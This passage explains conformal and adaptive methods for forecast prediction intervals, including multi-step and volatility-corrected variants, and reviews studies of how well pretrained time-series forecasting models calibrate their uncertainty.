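Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the interval according to its recent record. It replaces the target miss rate α with a working miss rate α_t and updates it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0405, and a hit raises it to 0.0505. A lower rate means a wider interval. With 99 past errors, the miss moves the half-width from the 95th smallest error to the 96th.

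One miss lowers the working rate by as much as 19 hits raise it, so the rate stays level only if the interval misses one outcome in 20. Four misses in a row lower it to 0.012, where the largest past error sets the width. A fifth makes the interval infinite, so it can't miss again until the rate recovers. The number of misses can therefore never exceed 5% of the forecasts by more than six, whatever the data. In 1,000 one-step forecasts, there can be at most 55 misses.

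The guarantee depends on those infinite intervals, so a forecaster who replaces them with finite ones loses it. Recovery is also slow. After four consecutive misses, it takes 76 consecutive hits to bring the rate back to 0.05, and the intervals may be too wide for much of that time. A larger step changes the rate faster in both directions but makes the widths more erratic.

### Several steps ahead

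The simplest extension to longer horizons keeps a separate list of errors for each horizon, which Sabashvili calls multi-step split conformal prediction. In the first section's rolling-origin example, with 120 months of data and a first fit on 60, there are 60 one-step errors and 49 twelve-step errors. The 95% half-width is the 58th smallest error one step ahead and the 48th smallest (the second largest) twelve steps ahead. For an *nnetar* forecast, the 60 origins require training 1,200 networks, far fewer than the 20,000 trained for one bootstrap interval on the lynx series.

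At longer horizons, forecast errors from neighbouring origins are correlated because they share shocks. For a random walk, the correlation between successive errors is 0.5 two steps ahead and 0.92 twelve steps ahead. In general, h-step errors behave approximately like a moving average of order h − 1, or MA(h − 1), in which each error combines the latest shock with the h − 1 before it. Errors from the same origin are also related, since the one-step error is part of the two-step error.

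Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, use both relationships in a method called AcMCP. At each horizon it updates the lower and upper limits separately, and the distance of each limit from the forecast changes for three reasons:

- The latest outcome was a hit or a miss.
- Misses have accumulated above or below the target over the whole record.
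- The method expects the coming error to be positive or negative. It averages the prediction of an MA(h − 1) model with that of a regression on the errors at shorter horizons, which it also has to predict.

The MA(h − 1) adjustment has limited power. The latest known h-step error belongs to a forecast made h steps ago, and the model captures correlation only up to lag h − 1, so it just predicts the average past error. Wang and Hyndman say that the purpose isn't to forecast the errors precisely. According to Wang and Girolimetto, AcMCP reaches the correct long-run coverage at each horizon under the same conditions as a simpler method without the error models, which are meant to make the intervals more efficient. Longer horizons need more history because the outcomes arrive later.

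### A benchmark on monthly sales

Sabashvili compared eight ways of setting 90% intervals for automatic ARIMA forecasts of more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with a 12-month horizon. The study kept every method at its default settings and ranked the methods by interval score.

| Method | Source of the width | Reached 90% coverage | Rank by interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split conformal | Past errors at each horizon | Yes | 1 |
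| ARIMA formula | Normal shocks | Yes | 2 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Past errors, with an adjusted miss rate | Yes | 3 |
| AcMCP | Past misses and predicted errors | Yes | Below the top three |
| Global-CP | Errors on other series | Yes | Below the top three |
| Nixtla's conformal option | Errors on several past windows | No | Below the top three |
| EnbPI | Errors on data left out of resampled fits | No | Below the top three |
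| SPCI | Error percentiles predicted from recent errors | No | Below the top three |

The ARIMA formula did better than its record on M3 suggests, reaching the target and finishing ahead of the adaptive rule. In a smaller test, Sabashvili found no significant difference among the top three methods, and the order became clear only with more series. The comparison uses ranks, which don't show the size of the gaps, so split conformal prediction may have won by very little.

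Some of the other results reflect the design of the benchmark. Global-CP aims to contain the whole 12-month path, so it uses a 99.2% interval at each month. The benchmark scores each month as a separate 90% interval, which penalizes the extra width. The methods also ran on two software libraries with different versions of automatic ARIMA. Sabashvili deliberately left out neural networks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether past errors help neural forecasts more than ARIMA forecasts. They could, since simulated neural intervals often start further from the target coverage.

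### Intervals that follow the volatility

The adaptive rule counts misses and ignores their size, so it treats a miss by one loaf and a miss by 100 alike. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use the size. They start from a model that already reports its own uncertainty and divide each forecast error by the reported standard deviation, which gives a standardized error e_t. If the reported uncertainty were always right, these errors would have a variance of 1 at all times. Cho and Matteson instead let the variance change according to a GARCH model, a standard tool for financial volatility:

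s_t² = ω + a·e²_{t−1} + b·s²_{t−1}.

The next interval is the reported one multiplied by s_t, with limits from an error distribution that can have heavy or uneven tails.

Suppose ω = 0.1, a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and s starts at 1. After an error of three reported standard deviations, the new variance is 0.1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 = 2.6, so s rises to 1.61 and the next interval is 61% wider. After the same error, an adaptive rule with a target miss rate of 0.2 and the step of 0.005 that Cho and Matteson used would move from an 80% interval to an 80.4% one.

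They tested the correction on four series, using three large forecasting models pretrained on many other series. To measure local reliability, they computed coverage in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took the root mean squared difference between those coverages and 80%. The table gives the results for the model Chronos at horizons of one to four steps. ACI stands for adaptive conformal inference.

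| Series | Overall coverage, ACI | Overall coverage, corrected | Local coverage error, ACI | Local coverage error, corrected | Median width, corrected compared with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, Washington | 80.3% | 82.3% | 10.0 points | 5.1 points | 7% wider |
| Colorado River flow | 80.4% | 80.3% | 19.2 points | 6.2 points | 24% narrower |
| Electricity demand, New York | 79.5% | 80.0% | 15.4 points | 5.7 points | 18% narrower |
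| Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena | 79.5% | 78.9% | 15.7 points | 6.4 points | 12% narrower |

The two methods have nearly the same overall coverage, but their local errors differ by a factor of two or three. Even ideal intervals would have a local error of about 4 points, because coverage over 100 independent forecasts varies that much by chance. The corrected intervals were therefore close to the best possible result. Cho and Matteson also tried other step sizes for the adaptive rule, but none consistently came near the corrected intervals.

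The advantage shrinks at longer horizons because GARCH predicts that volatility will return to its usual level. In the example above, the widening falls from 61% one step ahead to 15% sixteen steps ahead. At the 95% level, the correction remained the best method one to four steps ahead, but at longer horizons the adaptive rule became competitive on the river series. The 95% limits also depend more on the assumed error distribution because they lie further out in the tails.

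### Coverage in a given situation

A GARCH correction helps when periods of high volatility persist. It doesn't capture a change that depends on the current day's conditions, such as the market near the bakery, which is held on half of all days and raises the standard deviation of the sales shocks from 5 loaves to 15. Split conformal prediction gives a 95% interval of about ±24.7 loaves for every day. This interval covers sales on practically all ordinary days and 90% of market days, so its average coverage is 95%.

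*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. He and Yang's method, TRACK, gives more weight to past errors that occurred under conditions similar to the current ones. They divided the range of conditions into four regions and measured the coverage of one-step 90% intervals in each. The table uses the version of TRACK based on absolute errors.

| Data | Method | Overall coverage | Lowest region | Highest region | Average width |
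|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, changing noise | Split conformal | 89.8% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 4.58 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 90.0% | 71.4% | 99.5% | 4.65 |
| | TRACK | 90.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |
| Hourly bike rentals | Split conformal | 90.3% | 80.7% | 100.0% | 1.43 |
| | Adaptive conformal | 89.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 1.42 |
| | TRACK | 89.8% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 1.26 |
| Hourly wind power | Split conformal | 92.3% | 79.1% | 95.0% | 73.7 |
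| | Adaptive conformal | 90.5% | 76.0% | 93.4% | 67.7 |
| | TRACK | 90.7% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 65.0 |

The adaptive rule did barely better than plain split conformal prediction in the simulation, because conditions changed at random from one step to the next and recent misses carried no information about the next forecast. TRACK's intervals were also narrower on average, because they narrow more in quiet conditions than they widen in noisy ones.

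TRACK needs a lot of data. The simulated series had 5,000 observations and the two real ones had more than 13,000 each. He and Yang prove that the coverage error in a given situation shrinks slowly as the number of past errors grows. If the error distribution changes smoothly with one condition, halving the main term in their bound takes eight times as many errors, and with two conditions it takes 16 times as many. A long fitting window increases the bound, because neighbouring errors then come from nearly the same data.

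In a harder simulation, with a nonlinear process and persistent volatility, TRACK's coverage ranged from 85% to 90% across three regions, while the adaptive rule's ranged from 56% to 95%.

Neglia and colleagues also weight past errors by similarity, but they measure similarity with an untrained recurrent network with random weights. They describe the trade-off between using similar errors and using many errors with the effective number of errors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared error weights. If 99 errors have equal weights, the effective number is 99. A baker who counts only market days has about 50, and one who counts only rainy market days in December may have fewer than the 19 required for a finite 95% interval.

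More data can't remove the problem completely. Neglia and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, even for exchangeable data, no method can guarantee the stated coverage in every situation and for every possible distribution with intervals of finite length. Every method meant to achieve coverage in a given situation therefore relies on an assumption, such as that similar conditions produce similar errors.

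### Coverage of the whole path

All the guarantees above for multi-step forecasts apply to one horizon at a time. A simple way to cover the whole path is to divide the allowed miss rate among the steps. For a 95% chance of containing a complete 12-month path, each month gets a miss rate of 0.05/12, or 0.42%. A finite interval at that level requires at least 239 past errors at each horizon, or about 20 years of monthly errors after the first fit.

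The division also makes the intervals wider than necessary when errors at different horizons tend to occur together. In He and Yang's test on wind power, a method of this kind was designed to contain 90% of ten-hour paths but contained 97.8%.

Pang and Margellos treat a complete path as a single observation. They summarize each past path by one number, the largest error at any step after subtracting an allowance for that step, and apply the conformal rank to those numbers. Errors within a path can be correlated as long as the paths are exchangeable. The method suits a company with hundreds of similar, independent series. Ten years of monthly data from one bakery contain only ten separate 12-month paths, and ten paths can't support a guarantee above 91%. The forecaster also has to choose the allowances on a separate set of paths, which leaves fewer for calibration.

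He and Yang's multi-step version divides each squared error by the typical squared error at its horizon, then averages the results along the path. Its region contained 90.4% of the ten-hour wind paths and was about 13% smaller per dimension than the region obtained by dividing the miss rate among the hours. The region is an ellipsoid, so it has no separate limits for each hour. If the ten errors were independent and normal, the 90% ellipsoid would extend up to 4.0 standard deviations from the forecast at each step, while a band with the same path coverage would extend only 2.56. A forecaster who needs upper and lower lines on a chart would do better to calibrate the band directly.

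## Are the intervals of recent pretrained forecasting models calibrated?

A pretrained forecasting model is a large network trained once on series from many fields. A user gives it the history of a new series, called the context, and gets a forecast without fitting anything. The best models' intervals come close to their nominal coverage on average over many short-horizon forecasts. Their coverage can be much worse at a particular horizon or in particular conditions, and it usually declines at longer horizons.

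### Uncertainty as an output of the network

An *nnetar* network outputs one number, to which the software adds random shocks. Pretrained models output a whole distribution for each future step. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides them into four groups:

- Quantile models, such as Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, output the values that the outcome should fall below with probability 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.
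- Density models, such as the first Moirai models, output the parameters of a probability distribution, or of a mixture of several.
- Bin models, such as Chronos-T5, divide the range of values into bins and output a probability for each.
- Generators, such as Sundial, output sample paths, and the software computes quantiles from them.

Quantile models are trained to minimize the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. The expected loss is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast, for the same reason that the expected interval score is lowest at the correct limits. For an 80% interval, the interval score is ten times the sum of the pinball losses of the two limits, so these models are trained on much the same loss as Smyl's M4 network.

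Training this way avoids two problems with fitting a network to one series. The network learns interval widths from outcomes that come after the context, so it uses true forecast errors rather than residuals shrunk by overfitting. It also trains on many series with different behaviour, so it can learn how wide an interval must be when a short history leaves the behaviour unclear. *The Simulacrum* (Montero-Manso and Scharth, 2026) demonstrated the second effect by training networks on simulated autoregressions with five lags and 12 to 64 observations. The networks' intervals had the right coverage on average, whereas plug-in intervals from classical estimators covered too few outcomes.

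A 95% interval needs the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which many quantile models were not trained to predict. The 10% and 90% quantiles give only an 80% interval, and *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that extrapolating to the more extreme levels is unreliable without retraining.

### Five pretrained models and two baselines

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretrained quantile models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) with automatic ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each dataset. The six datasets were hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings every five minutes, heart rates every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patent filings. Every model forecast 64 steps ahead.

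Their main measure is the probabilistic calibration error, or PCE. For each level q from 10% to 90%, they took the share of outcomes below the predicted q-quantile and its distance from q. The PCE is the average of the nine distances:

PCE = (1/9) × Σ |q − share of outcomes below the q-quantile|.

The PCE is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. Adler and colleagues loosely treat values below 0.05 as good, which is lenient. If forecast errors are normal and the intervals are 27% too narrow, the PCE is about 0.05, but the 80% intervals cover only 65% of outcomes.

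The PCE doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. To check this, Adler and colleagues compared nominal and actual coverage for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals and averaged the differences. The average nominal level is 50%, so a calibrated model would have 50% in the right-hand columns below.

| Data | PCE, pretrained | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | Average coverage, pretrained | Average coverage, N-BEATS | Average coverage, ARIMA |
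|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | 49–52% | 54% | 85% |
| Shop sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | 45–53% | 70% | 76% |
| Glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | 47–55% | 67% | 78% |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | 40–56% | 74% | 91% |
| Crime | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 49–54% | 71% | 84% |
| Patents | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | 30–47% | 18% | 47% |

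On five of the six datasets, every pretrained model had a lower PCE than both baselines. The pretrained models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide, although YingLong's were too narrow on heart rates. Adler and colleagues say the models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models because their training loss directly rewards calibration.

The ARIMA results are doubtful. Adler and colleagues also forecast pure independent noise, for which the correct interval is as wide as the spread of the data. The pretrained models' intervals were 0.98 to 1.05 times that width, while ARIMA's were 2.03 times. Even 64 observations are enough to estimate the size of independent shocks to within about 10%, so the ARIMA baseline was most likely set up incorrectly. In Ellis's M3 test, ARIMA's intervals were instead too narrow, with 80% intervals covering 74% of outcomes. The comparison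 with N-BEATS isn't affected by this problem.

All seven models were poorly calibrated on the patent data. Chronos-Bolt's average coverage was 47%, only 3 points too low, but its PCE was 0.176. If width were the only fault, a 3-point shortfall would give a PCE of about 0.01, so most of the error must come from intervals in the wrong place. Adler and colleagues suggest that the point forecasts were poor because each value depends directly on only the one or two before it. But glucose readings have the same property, and the pretrained models were well calibrated on them. The patent forecasts also ran more than five years ahead from a context of under eleven years.

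### Forecasting beyond one pass

A pretrained model predicts a block of steps in one pass, for example 64. To forecast further, the software usually adds predicted values to the context and runs the model again. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Median feedback adds the median forecast (or the mean) to the context, so the model runs once per block. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM do this by default.
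- Branching makes nine copies of the context and extends each with a different quantile of the first block. The nine runs give nine quantiles each, or 81 values per step, which the software reduces to nine quantiles again. Moirai 2.0 uses this method.
- Path sampling draws a random value at each step from the predicted distribution, adds the draws to the context and repeats, just as software simulates a neural autoregression. Adler and colleagues used 100 paths. The model Toto forecasts this way.

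Suppose a model predicts 64 steps per pass and correctly represents a series as a random walk with shock size σ. At step 64, its 80% interval correctly extends 10.3σ on each side of the forecast. Median feedback then gives the model the median of step 64 as if it were an observed value. The interval at step 65 extends only 1.3σ on each side, because it accounts for one new shock and none of the previous 64.

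The table gives the coverage of the 80% intervals.

| Method | Step 64 | Step 65 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median feedback | 80% | 13% | 64% |
| Branching | 80% | 73% | 67% |
| Path sampling | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Branching keeps part of the uncertainty because its nine copies span only the 10% to 90% quantiles and never continue from the most extreme 20% of possible outcomes. Path sampling continues from all outcomes, in proportion to their predicted probability.

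Real models don't do as well as this ideal one. Adler and colleagues forecast 256 steps ahead on four of the datasets and compared branching with path sampling. Path sampling generally had the lower calibration error, but both methods gave intervals that were too narrow. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, average coverage was often below 35% when it should have been 50%. Longer blocks helped because the model then uses its own predictions as input less often. TiRex and YingLong, which can predict all 256 steps without this feedback, tended to be better calibrated.

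Path sampling can also produce paths that spread too little. Within a block, the model outputs a separate distribution for each step, and the software draws each value independently, so a sampled block jumps around more than a real series would. If the model's next forecast depends on an average of recent values, the independent errors partly cancel in that average, which reduces the spread. Adler and colleagues expect this bias to grow with block length, but in their tests the benefit of fewer repetitions was larger.

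### Why a good score can hide poor calibration

Earlier studies judged pretrained models by the interval score or the pinball loss averaged over several quantiles. Adler and colleagues object that these scores combine calibration with accuracy. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest pinball loss of all seven models, 56.3 against 56.6 for TiRex, even though it was less well calibrated, with a PCE of 0.141 against 0.031. Across the series in a dataset, the scores also tended to rise with the error of the point forecast.

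An adapted version of the experiment by Gneiting and colleagues in the first section shows why. One forecaster sees each day's weather but issues 80% intervals that are 30% too narrow, so they cover 63% of outcomes. Another ignores the weather and issues the same calibrated 80% interval every day. The miscalibrated forecaster has the better average interval score (3.8 against 5.0, where lower is better) because its intervals are far more informative.

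That preference is reasonable when choosing between forecasts, but the score doesn't show whether an 80% interval contains 80% of outcomes. The PCE measures calibration, but the forecaster who ignores the weather gets a perfect result. On the glucose data, four of the five pretrained models were well calibrated, but their intervals were at least 91% as wide as the overall spread of the readings, so they gave little information about the future.

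### A finer test of 14 models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* evaluates 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from a public benchmark, with no ARIMA or other baseline. It uses the PCE from Adler and colleagues, which pools all forecast steps. If 80% intervals cover 90% of outcomes at one step and 70% at another, the pooled coverage is 80% even though neither step is calibrated. The paper therefore also computes the PCE separately at each step and reports the average over steps and the worst step.

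| Model | Type | Pooled PCE | Average over steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Density | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.158 |
| TiRex | Quantile | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantile | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.154 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantile | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantile | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.171 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.194 |
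| Sundial | Generator | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 |

Each separate step has fewer outcomes, so chance alone raises the values in the last two columns. In a resampling test, the difference between the pooled and the step-by-step error was larger than chance would explain in 82% of the cases tested. A small Moirai model forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled PCE of 0.008, which looks almost perfect, but its coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at some hours of the day. These errors cancelled over the 48-hour forecast.

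The researchers also grouped forecasts by their predicted value. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, more than a quarter of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Across models and datasets, high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low.

The two studies agree closely on what they both measure. The pooled PCE averaged over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues, including patents, is 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt, compared with 0.050 and 0.051 here. Calibration also worsened with the horizon in both studies. On 21 datasets with short and long versions, the pooled error rose from 0.056 to 0.097 as the average forecast length grew from 49 to 737 steps, and the error at the worst step rose from 0.130 to 0.297.

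The two studies differ on how far to trust the models. Adler and colleagues concluded that pretrained models are generally well calibrated, but they tested only quantile models and used the pooled measure. The newer study also tested other kinds of models, and the 80% intervals of two of them, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, covered only 40% of outcomes.

The newer study also tested more extreme quantiles for four models. For Chronos-2, the average coverage error at the 5% quantile was 3.3 percentage points, so a tail meant to hold 5% of outcomes might typically hold 2% or 8%. This error is smaller than the 5.8 points at the 10% quantile but larger in proportion to the tail, and a 95% interval depends on even smaller tails.

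A forecaster can partly repair such errors by relabelling the quantiles. If only 77% of past outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals, the software uses a wider pair of quantiles for later 90% intervals. In the study, the researchers fitted one relabelling per dataset on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest. It reduced the pooled PCE by 37% but the step-by-step PCE by only 19%. One relabelling moves every step in the same direction, so it can't widen the intervals at one hour and narrow them at another. The conformal methods that keep separate errors for each horizon don't have this restriction.

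### Coverage figures for newer models

Developers have begun to publish coverage for their own models. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, tested their model ApolloPFN and the older TabPFN-TS on hourly electricity prices in five markets, one and two days ahead. ApolloPFN's 80% intervals covered 77% to 83% of outcomes, and TabPFN-TS's covered 73% to 80%. Each figure comes from about 50 forecast windows, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

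Both models' 20% intervals looked much too wide on hourly solar power, where they covered 46% and 52% of outcomes. This is probably because solar output is zero every night. If a model correctly predicts zero with certainty, all its quantiles are zero and the outcome always counts as covered. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of calibration for any series that often repeats the same value, such as sales of a product with many days of no demand.

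*$t_0$* (2026) reports results for another new model on 97 forecasting tasks. Coverage was 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points below nominal for the two intervals tested. These figures are pooled, so errors at individual steps could be larger.

Ebrahim and colleagues compared Google's TimesFM-3 with automatic ARIMA on simulated series, extending their forecasts to 48 steps.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3, coverage of 80% interval | ARIMA, coverage of 80% interval |
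|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| 25 to 48 | 76.0% | 72.0% |

ARIMA's intervals were too narrow here, which is further reason to doubt the very wide ones that Adler and colleagues obtained. TimesFM-3 did better at both ranges, but its advantage may not hold on real data, because Google trained it partly on synthetic series that may resemble the test processes. It also failed on one kind of series, in which growth had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began. With 200 observations of history, it forecast a decline to 128 by step 48. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast declines.

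Average coverage can hide poor coverage in some periods as well as at some forecast steps. Cho and Matteson tracked the 80% intervals of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on daily bike rentals, and in some runs of 100 forecasts the coverage fell below 60%.

### A small network fitted to one series

Neither calibration study tested a network like *nnetar*. The closest comparison is N-BEATS, but Adler and colleagues trained one network on all the series in each dataset, and it learned to output a distribution. Its intervals were mostly too wide, but that is weak evidence about a network that draws shocks from its own residuals. Wu's tests on the M4 series are closer evidence, and their 95% intervals covered too few outcomes in every setting.

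The good results for pretrained models probably depend on training with many series, so they don't carry over to small networks. Even training with many series doesn't ensure the right coverage for each one. In the simulations of Montero-Manso and Scharth, intervals from networks trained for average accuracy covered too many outcomes for some autoregressions and too few for others. The researchers largely removed these differences by simulating many series from each process and penalizing the network whenever its coverage for a process was wrong. A forecaster can't do this with a single real series, which has only one history.

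The long-horizon results apply more directly to small networks. *nnetar* samples paths one step at a time, so its intervals accumulate uncertainty. Because each draw depends on the one before, its paths don't have the artificial jumps of independently sampled blocks. However, a 12-step forecast reuses the network's output 11 times, whereas a pretrained model with a 64-step block forecasts all 12 steps at once.
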